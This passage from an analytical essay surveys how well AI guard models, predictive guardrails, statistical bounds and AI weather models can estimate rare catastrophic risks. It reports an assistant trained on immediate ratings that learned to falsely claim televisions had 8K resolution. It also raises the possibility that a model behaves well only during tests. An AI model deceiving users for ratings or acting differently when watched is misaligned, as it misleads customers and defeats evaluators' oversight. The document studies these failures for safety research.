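Theory leaves open whether explicit simulation helps, so the evidence has to come from experiments. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of judging a chatbot's advice. The researchers trained small language models as shop assistants, restaurant guides and course advisers. In the shop, a customer wanted a certain feature and chose among three products whose details only the assistant could fully see. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations, either immediately (the baseline) or after a simulation of the purchase and of how well the product met the customer's needs. The simulation therefore covered one decision and its result.

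Buying a product without the required feature counted as a utility of −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying a suitable product as up to 1, depending on the price. Training the assistant on immediate ratings raised the customer's satisfaction, but true utility fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome raised both satisfaction and true utility, and utility ended above zero.

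Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot can sway a customer's guess about the future but not a separate simulation. That is a good reason to keep the predictor separate from the system it judges. The experiment is weaker evidence that working out consequences improves judgment, because the simulated purchase also revealed product details that the customer had lacked. A model predicting distant harm may have no such details to look up, since no table records, for example, whether a reservoir gate will stick in October.

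#### Guards that forecast before they judge

Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, tested forecasting more directly. They trained a guard model to watch an AI agent at work, write a short summary, with no fixed number of steps, of how the rest of the run would go, and then label the run safe or unsafe. They compared this guard with versions that lacked the forecast and with one that received a summary of what really happened next.

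| Version | Average attack success rate on three tests | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Guard trained without forecasting | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| Guard trained to forecast, but judging without a forecast | 0.123 | 0.56 |
| Full guard | 0.072 | 0.68 |
| Guard given the true future | 0.052 | 0.68 |

The guard provided most of its protection without forecasting. Forecasting halved the number of attacks that still succeeded and stopped the guard from interfering with harmless work, which is at least as important for a detector that must avoid false alarms. But forecasts helped only if the judge had learned to use them. When Xiong and colleagues trained forecasting and judging separately, the attack success rate was 0.254, much worse than without forecasting. When they rewarded forecasts only for matching what actually happened, the rate was 0.145, hardly better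 than without forecasting. Part of the benefit may therefore come from giving the judge a place to write down what matters.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, avoided long rollouts because, they argue, errors build up from one predicted state to the next and an attacker may interfere at any stage. Their guard predicts one step ahead on a computer screen and adds a general description of how the action will affect the rest of the task. In a test, it labelled individual actions correctly 90.6% of the time, against 89.5% for the best guard that judged only the present state. Its false-alarm rate was 4.5%, compared with 2.5% for one of the non-predictive guards.

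That labelling test contained only attacks that the researchers class as short-term risks. On tasks with delayed harm, such as storing a password in plain text, an older AI agent followed the safety rules in 100% of cases with the predictive guard, and in 93.2% with either a non-predictive guard or no guard. The percentages correspond to about 44 tasks, so the difference is three tasks. The agent also followed the rules in 100% of cases when it was simply told to be safe, but it then completed only 2.3% of its tasks.

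#### Agents that receive predictions

Accurate predictions don't help a system that ignores them. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models, all now old, the option to simulate an action before taking it in navigation tasks, puzzles and robot manipulation. The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate, and each call simulated one action. Most models did slightly worse on average with the simulator, except those in the GPT-5 family. Some used it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. Forcing them to simulate did not reliably help either.

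These tasks measured success, not safety. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for safety, with newer models, in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Each agent worked with no predictions, with advisory predictions that it could request and ignore, or with binding predictions that could block an action until the agent revised it. The predictor described the next step and summarised possible later risks. The digital score measures how well the agent followed rules on tools and data. The household score is the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe.

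| Agent | Digital: none | Digital: advisory | Digital: binding | Household: none | Household: advisory | Household: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 |

Binding predictions made all four agents safer in the digital tasks but required about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The household results are mixed, and some of the differences are probably noise. For example, GPT-5.6-Terra scored 5.5 points lower on the household tasks when it could request advisory predictions, even though it never requested one.

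It is unclear how much of the digital improvement came from foresight. Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations that Qwen3.5-27B received with irrelevant text but kept the predictor's verdict on each action. The safety score rose by another 3.5 points, and task completion fell by 10.5. When they reversed both the verdicts and the explanations, the safety score reached 90.1, but the agent completed almost nothing. An agent that repeatedly has to stop and start again breaks fewer rules, whatever the reason. Running each action in an exact copy of the environment, which gives a correct one-step prediction, produced a safety score of 84.7, about the same as with the language model's predictions.

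Zhao and colleagues also made the most direct test of whether a judge should use rollouts. Using recorded runs, they asked seven models whether a particular later action would break a rule, up to six actions ahead in digital tasks and three in household tasks. They compared asking for the answer directly with having the model predict the run step by step and use each predicted step to judge the next. Neither method was consistently better. When Qwen3.5-27B had the full rules and judged six actions ahead, the step-by-step method was more accurate overall but missed more real violations. With both methods, several models missed more violations in later actions than in the first.

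In this test a model had to predict another AI agent's next action, and an early mistake could make all the later predictions wrong. Rollouts may work better for water in a reservoir, where a program can calculate each step from physics. They would have less of an advantage for the repair crew, whose next action is as hard to predict as the agent's.

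## What can be inferred about catastrophes that have never been observed

Whether or not a judge runs rollouts, it needs evidence to estimate the chance that the dam fails, and this dam has never failed. A record with no failures puts an upper bound on the risk, but that bound is usually much higher than people expect.

### The zero-event bound

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest p that still fits a clean record reasonably well:

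(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons when some were reporting operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has lost none of 300 patients can rule out only a death rate above about 1%.

For a dam with fifty years of records and no failure, the upper limit on the yearly risk of failure is 6%. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 years of records without a failure. Showing that an AI system's rate of catastrophic outputs is below one in a million would take about three million correctly labeled outputs, none of them catastrophic. The trials also have to be relevant, since fifty autumns with a low lake are weak evidence about whether the dam would hold with a high one.

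Rollouts do not remove this limit, because they add no observations of the real valley. If a computer simulates three million autumns and the dam survives them all, the failure rate in the model is below one in a million, but the real dam's failure rate could be higher.

A system can also look safe because it has had too few trials. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports an experiment in which a software tool was meant to fail at random, at rates of 1 in 1,000 or lower. The tool never failed in 90 sets of up to 50 trials. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a set of 50 trials has a 95% chance of containing no failures, and on a graph that result looks the same as an effect that has disappeared.

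Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change an estimate of a model's harm rate. Suppose a model answers harmfully on either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and both rates seem equally likely. After 520 prompts with no harmful answer, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. When one possible rate is twice the other, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful answer at least halve the odds of the higher rate only if it is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that current test suites are large enough for common harms but orders of magnitude too small for rare ones.

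Improving a test helps more than running it for longer. If a procedure finds harm 90% of the time in a dangerous system and 10% of the time in a safe one, a single run that finds no harm is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm in Kaur's example. At the dam, opening the gates under a heavy load of water would be closer to such a test than watching another dry autumn.

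Developers also worry about kinds of failure that they haven't thought of. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the probability that the next output fails in a new way. The bound stays valid even if developers check it after every test and stop once it is low enough. On records of coding agents at work, the method gave tighter bounds than a standard one.

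Like any estimate of tail risk, this bound covers only failures that its catastrophe detector can catch. Li and colleagues allow a cheap, imperfect judge to supply some of the labels, but the rest must be correct. They also assume that test requests resemble those in real use, or differ from them in a known way.

#### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss a common requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

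For an observer with no prior opinion, they calculate that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50%. Reaching even odds of a further billion hours takes a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

An observer can start with a more favourable opinion, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. Somebody who wants even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for a thousand essentially has to believe in the million hours beforehand. The developer's track record doesn't add much. If a way of building software has succeeded n times out of n, the estimated chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten successes. Repairs add uncertainty, because each one may introduce a new fault. Littlewood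 and Strigini conclude that engineers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time.

#### How much the prior matters

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how strongly prior beliefs can affect the estimated probability of an event that has not yet been observed. In its example, doctors try a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients.

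The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old risk. But suppose a doctor expected the new agent to be about as safe as the old one, and was 95% sure its risk was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, that doctor should estimate a risk of 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. Even priors that statisticians use to represent ignorance give upper limits from almost zero to 1.8%.

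Choosing the highest plausible rate isn't always cautious. If it's a false-alarm rate, a higher figure makes each alarm look less likely to be real. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the 3/n limit as the false-alarm rate made the chance that she had the disorder about 2%. Using the average rate that Winkler and colleagues expected, given expert advice and the data, made it about 5%. Users of a catastrophe detector could likewise underestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

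### Theories that the data cannot separate

Sometimes even unlimited records would not help, because data shift the odds between two theories only if the theories give the data different probabilities. If the lake has never stayed high for months, the theory that the dam is sound and the theory that its foundation has a hidden flaw predict every past reading equally well. With the earlier probabilities of 0.90 and 0.02, the odds would stay at 45 to 1 even after another five thousand years of autumns with low water.

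If somebody had given the flaw a probability of 0.02% instead of 2%, the new schedule's estimated risk would have been about 0.001 instead of 0.011, and nobody could have told from records of the dam's past which probability was right. Acting on the worst plausible theory would still take the flaw into account, but it would lead to overcaution.

A different kind of data can distinguish the theories. Suppose engineers test the foundation by drilling, and the test finds such a flaw 80% of the time and never gives a false alarm. A clean result is five times as likely if the dam is sound as if it is flawed, so it raises the odds that the dam is sound to 225 to 1. The engineers could also raise the lake slightly and measure seepage, but this helps only if the flaw would leak before it gave way.

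Without such a test, the prior has to come from another source, such as the share of similar foundations that turned out to be flawed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and rough, disputed expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. Using them is sensible for somebody who has to decide, but it doesn't make the label objective, since two careful experts with different priors could study the same records and label the schedule differently.

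Tests of AI systems have a similar gap. A benign assistant and one that behaves well only during tests may give identical answers on every test. Kaur adds that if a model recognises a test and chooses one strategy for all of it, thousands of answers may be evidence of little more than that one choice.

### Validation by parts

Engineers often estimate the risk of a disaster before it happens by separately testing the events that could lead to it. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Suppose one branch of the reservoir's fault tree has four events, all of which must occur in the same autumn to cause an accident.

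| Link | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| A very large storm arrives. | 0.02 |
| The flood warning reaches the operators late. | 0.1 |
| A gate sticks. | 0.05 |
| The repair crew cannot reach the dam in time. | 0.01 |

If the links are independent, the chance of failure is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, which is well within a limit of 1 in 100,000. Showing this directly would take about three million autumns. Applying the 3/n rule to each link would take clean records of 150 autumns, 30 warnings, 60 gate tests and 300 call-outs. (With 95% confidence in each of the four limits, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.) This is a huge saving, and for many engineered systems it is the only practical method.

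Suppose the storm that delays the warning also floods the road, so the crew fails to arrive in half of such storms. The last factor then rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The total rises fiftyfold, to 1 in 20,000, which puts the schedule over the limit.

The separate tests could all have been accurate. The crew really did arrive on 99% of call-outs, but most of those were in ordinary weather. The calculation needs the probability of each link given all the earlier ones:

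P(storm) × P(late warning, given the storm) × P(stuck gate, given both) × P(no crew, given all three).

To measure the last factor directly, the company would need call-outs during large storms with late warnings. On the original figures, these occur once every 500 autumns, so the company would again have too little data.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that components tend to fail together because they share an environment, and that a fault tree may leave out a cause of failure. Having separate teams write programs for the same task is only a partial remedy, because the programs still tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several such programs improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement about how much. The same caution applies to using several AI models as judges. If two judges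 each miss 1 catastrophe in 100, the chance that both miss the same one is 1 in 10,000 only if their mistakes are unrelated. If they find the same outputs difficult to judge, the chance could be close to 1 in 100.

Near misses can expose these connections before a dam fails. Suppose a company has 30 years of records from 100 similar dams, or 3,000 autumns. A very large storm and a late warning should have coincided about six times. The crew probably arrived every time if flooded roads are unrelated to the storms, but probably failed to arrive about three times if the storms flood the roads. The company could learn which is true even if no gate had ever stuck. But the method works only for disasters with milder versions, and a foundation that gives way without leaking first doesn't produce near misses.

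A world model has an advantage over a list of four numbers here because the same simulated rain can fill the lake, delay the warning and cover the road in a single rollout. The modeller doesn't have to estimate the connection between these events separately, but does have to include the road in the model.

Another response is to remove the links that nobody can measure. *Design for Validation*, a paper on digital flight controls, proposes building systems whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that engineers cannot determine accurately. British nuclear guidelines took a similar approach, according to Littlewood and Strigini. A safety case could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that required a lower risk needed separate safety mechanisms. A reservoir could have an ungated overflow channel, which would carry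 surplus water past the dam whether or not the crew arrived. A judge could then label a schedule with more confidence, because the answer would depend mainly on the sizes of the storm and the channel.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a careful analysis of the links puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the full probability is

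P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

which is about a hundred times the reported risk. (In the paper's own example, the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, and the total is just over one in a million.) Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possible flaw. Refining the model until it reports one in a trillion would barely change the total.

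A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They divide the possible errors into three groups:

- The theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it.
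- The model may leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.
- The calculation may contain a mistake. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

For the reservoir, the theory of how water flows is very reliable, and a missing road is the more likely problem.

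Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the risk that it would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure for the Large Hadron Collider. A physicist said the probability of a black-hole disaster was below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support.

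The hardest term to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. Littlewood and Strigini describe the conservative option of assuming that the system fails whenever an assumption is false. In the example, that would put the overall risk at 1 in 1,000, and a detector with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would reject everything. If the risk given a flawed argument is instead the 1 in 10,000 used above, the schedule passes easily, so the label depends on an estimate that is close to a guess.

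One objection is that a flaw could mean the true risk is lower than reported. But an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, while it can be too low by far more. Another objection is that, by this argument, no action is permissible, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel.

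This reply is less helpful for the reservoir, where the old and new schedules differ in ways that matter. The old schedule has been used for fifty years, so an error in the flood model probably matters less for it. But fifty years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly risk above 6%, so they don't show how much less the error matters.

Independent arguments reduce the problem. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider relied partly on the theory that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. It also included a separate argument that if such black holes were stable and could consume the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would have created similar ones that destroyed dense stars, yet astronomers still see such stars. For the dam, a flood model and a physical scale model might provide similarly independent checks, but three neural networks trained on the same records would not, because the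 same gap in the records could affect all of them. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a model's predictions of smaller, more common disasters against the historical record.

### Whether survivors' records understate catastrophes

Ord and colleagues believe the accelerator analysis contained a flaw. The analysis relied on the fact that similar collisions in nature had not destroyed planets or stars. Critics objected that people could exist only on a planet that had survived, however dangerous the collisions were.

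In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimates based on historical records are too low for events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, because no one could observe a past catastrophe that would have prevented later observers from existing. They call these unobservable catastrophes the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model has one period, in which an enormous eruption occurs with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q. Let P be 0.5 and Q be 0.1. Among the cases in which observers exist afterwards, the share with an eruption is

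PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in history as a guide to events that would certainly kill everyone. They suggest using evidence from outside the Earth's past. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, whether or not an explosion has ever threatened the Earth.

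Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is necessary. The calculation above uses a known P to work out what survivors will probably find, but survivors already know what they found and want to infer P.

Suppose people look back over 110 periods and find 10 eruptions, none of them fatal. The probability of one particular history of this kind is

P¹⁰ × (1 − P)¹⁰⁰ × 0.1¹⁰.

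The last factor is the chance of surviving ten eruptions, and it is the same whatever P is. The product of the other factors is highest when P is 1/11, the observed rate. The chance of anyone surviving all 110 periods is about 1 in 12,000 if P is 1/11, but about 3 in 10²⁹ if P is 0.5, the estimate reached by treating the record as a 5.5-fold underestimate. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and this evidence cancels the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.

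Thomas argues that people can learn from humanity's survival even though nobody could have observed anything else. The usual analogy for the opposing view is a fishing net with six-inch holes, whose catch is no evidence about smaller fish. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has large holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. He also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can clearly count human survival as evidence, and a human with the same information has no reason to reach a different conclusion.

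Thomas expects disagreement over one assumption in the reply, that people should trust ordinary known chances even when an event affects how many observers will exist. Some theories of how to reason from one's own existence do not generally allow this. But *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion from a rival theory, in which people reason as if they were randomly chosen observers. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another forum post, also defends the simple historical estimate. Thomas has the stronger argument, because his calculation uses everything the survivors know. If he is right, critics of the accelerator analysis were wrong to say it had this particular flaw.

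If Ćirković and colleagues are right, a world model trained on history will underestimate the probability of world-ending events, by a larger factor for deadlier events. Developers would have to correct its estimates or add evidence from outside the Earth's past. If Thomas is right, the model can use the record without correction, but the record is still short. Our species has existed for about 200,000 years, so the 3/n rule puts an upper bound of about 1.5 in 100,000 a year on the natural risk of extinction. That bound does not apply to risks from technologies that are only a few years old.

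Similar limits apply to extrapolation from smaller disasters. A curve fitted to past wars or epidemics may imply a serious chance of a world-ending one. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropically Blind* distrusts replacing such a curve with one that implies a lower chance because no such event has happened. On Thomas's account, the absence is real evidence, but it may be weak. If the first curve implies one such event every 1,000 years on average, the chance of seeing none in 500 years is still about 61%.

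None of this affects the reservoir directly, because a broken dam leaves plenty of people to record the failure. Ordinary survivorship bias is a greater danger there. Thomas describes a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. The fact that none of them died of a heart attack is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had picked ten young people at random and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Developers who collect maintenance logs only from dams that are still standing make the researcher's mistake. In their data, no postponed inspection has led to a dam failure, so a model trained on it could learn that postponing inspections is safe.

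## How predictive models have performed outside their data

To judge the reservoir schedule, a model has to predict how a storm, a gate and a repair crew will behave. Weather forecasting is the best test of a learned world model because forecasts can be checked against new observations every few hours. It is also directly relevant to the reservoir example, where a large storm is the first in the series of events that breaks the dam.

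An AI weather model works much like the world models described earlier. Developers train a neural network on a reconstruction of past weather, usually ERA5, to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours later. The model repeats this step to produce a rollout of about ten days. These models now beat the best physics-based ones on many average measures. A good average score is weak evidence that a model can predict catastrophes, so the useful tests use weather more extreme than anything in the training data.

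### Storms missing from the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a test by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. They removed every sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which eliminated nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms. Two more training sets lacked strong storms in just one region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of these sets and five on the full data.

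The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa. The models trained on the full data or the control set predicted the falling pressure fairly well, although they made the storms somewhat too weak. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. If a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in one day in 2023, but every forecast from these models predicted that it would weaken from the start.

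Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem, because these models were as accurate as the others on everyday global weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the strong ones. Nothing in their forecasts indicated an error either. A flood model could fail in the same way.

The models whose training data lacked strong storms from only one ocean did much better. They predicted that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 in the western Pacific their forecasts were about as good as those of models trained on the full data. Training on strong storms outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressure, had not helped, because a different mechanism drives them. FourCastNet generalized to a new place, but not to a new strength or a new mechanism. It is an early model that takes little compute to train, and Sun and colleagues expect newer models to share the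 weakness but do not show that they do.

A storm over Dubai in April 2024 tested three newer AI weather models. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. The third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 mm.

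GraphCast probably learned to forecast rain as heavy as that of Dubai's 2024 storm from similar storms in other regions, rather than by extrapolating from weaker rain. Sun and colleagues call this translocation. They briefly retrained GraphCast on data in which they had capped the rainfall of similar storms elsewhere at 30 mm and left Dubai's own records unchanged. Its forecast for the 2024 storm dropped to slightly above 30 mm, while its predictions of the winds and of global weather stayed about as good as before.

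A model can still underpredict extreme events when its training data includes a few comparable ones. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm for five of the heaviest storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, which brought 90 to 100 mm, even though its training data included one that brought 126 mm. This is partly due to smoothing. When a model can't predict exactly where a small patch of intense rain will fall, spreading the rain out reduces its average error.

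For a dam, this is a reason to collect records from other valleys where similar dams have faced larger floods. Those records would probably improve a model's predictions more than data from another fifty years without a large flood in the same valley, but they would not help it predict a kind of failure that has never happened anywhere.

### Records, misses and false alarms

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) is the largest comparison of AI and physics-based forecasts of unprecedented weather. It compares several AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The paper counts a record whenever the weather at one point on the map goes beyond anything seen there in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition,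 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, since one heatwave breaks records at many neighbouring points.

Although most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES over all weather, HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far an event exceeded the previous record, as if their predictions were capped near the highest value in the training data. The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, so using several of them would not provide independent judgments.

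However, testing models only on weather records that were set favours any model that predicts records often. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counted false alarms, using forecasts for 2022. Zhang, its second author, led the earlier comparison.

| Model | Heat records missed | Heat alarms that were false | Wind records missed | Wind alarms that were false |
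|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records, but about two-thirds of its predictions of heat records were false alarms. Aurora missed far more, but was usually right when it predicted a heat record. HRES therefore ranks first on a score that ignores false alarms, while Aurora ranks first in most cases on a score that penalises them heavily. Biegert and colleagues found that the forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes, and that the models differed mainly in how readily they predicted one. But HRES also came out ahead when Zhang and colleagues had used measures that count false alarms, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement.

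A developer could easily make the same mistake by testing a catastrophe detector only on known disasters and counting how many it catches. A detector that flags everything would get a perfect score on this test but would be useless for estimating tail risk.

#### Forecasts that give a range

The AI models in those comparisons each gave a single best guess. Their training pushes that guess towards the average of the possible outcomes, which is rarely extreme. Judging tail risk requires the whole range of possible outcomes, which newer AI models supply by producing dozens of different forecasts.

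In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared two probabilistic AI models with the European Centre's 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, but only 9% to 17% were hotter than every forecast from the AI model WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2's probabilities were also good. Records occurred about 0.97 times as often as it predicted, compared with 1.48 times as often for the physics-based forecasts.

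These results contradict the simple claim that AI models cannot predict records. They are still compatible with the deleted-storm experiment, because a local heat record is usually only modestly hotter than the place's previous record, and the training data probably include similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say they have not ruled out limits on extrapolation, and their study covers one variable in one year.

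Experts' reconstructions of the weather also disagree about which records happened. One dataset had 622,799 heat records for 2022 and another had 795,818, with only 317,268 in common. Measured against the first, the AI models lost much of their lead, and at some hours the physics-based forecasts beat them. Readings from 5,778 weather stations again favoured the AI models, but by a smaller margin. Between 50% and 52% of station records were hotter than every AI forecast, while 62% to 63% were hotter than every physics-based forecast. People labelling the distant effects of advice will agree less often than meteorologists do, because they have no instrument to measure those effects.

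In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm position better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But FGN underestimated the strongest winds, which the physics-based forecasts predicted more accurately. This is likely because FGN was trained on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds.

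Better data seem to have fixed much of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which was trained on a cyclone database as well as general weather data. In live use since June 2025, it has predicted storm strength better than specialised physics-based models. Its training data contained strong storms, so this does not show that it could predict them without such examples. A model that is good on average can also fail when a storm behaves unusually. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that, from 2020 to 2024, Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better overall than physics-based models but did badly on rare sudden turns.

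### What known physics contributes

Physical laws still apply to storms that nobody has seen. For example, an engineer can calculate how fast water will flow through a gate even when a lake is higher than it has ever been. Ning Lin and Kerry Emanuel rely on this to study "gray swans", events that nobody has observed or expected but that can be predicted by combining physical knowledge with historical data. *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy* describes how they model the storm surges that possible cyclones would cause and estimate the probability that a surge will exceed each height in a year, such as 1 in 1,000.

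Physics-based forecasts can still give poor probabilities. Around 40% of heat records were hotter than every forecast. Wessel and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction, fitted to two earlier years of forecasts, cut that share to between 9% and 16%, but the corrected forecasts predicted more records than occurred.

It is also unclear whether teaching physical laws to a neural network would let it extrapolate. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, argue that such constraints keep learned world models from drifting into physically impossible predictions. But Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet violated the balance between wind and pressure that holds in real cyclones. It did so near the centre of the storm, whether or not it had been trained on strong cyclones. The models trained on the full data still predicted Category 5 storms far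 better, so the lack of examples hurt the forecasts more than the failure to follow this physical law.

Using a physics-based model to produce the missing examples is more promising. An AI model can use little computation to estimate which of many simulations are heading towards an extreme storm, and the physics-based model, which needs much more computation, then runs those in detail. Developers can add the resulting storms to the AI model's training data. For the reservoir, engineers could simulate floods much larger than any on record. The learned model would then be only as reliable as the equations in those simulations, but the equations for water are good.

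#### Fifty years of climate projections

Physics-based projections also have a long record outside their data. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened afterwards. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. The count rose to 14 after accounting for differences between the levels of greenhouse gases and other influences that the modellers had assumed and those that occurred.

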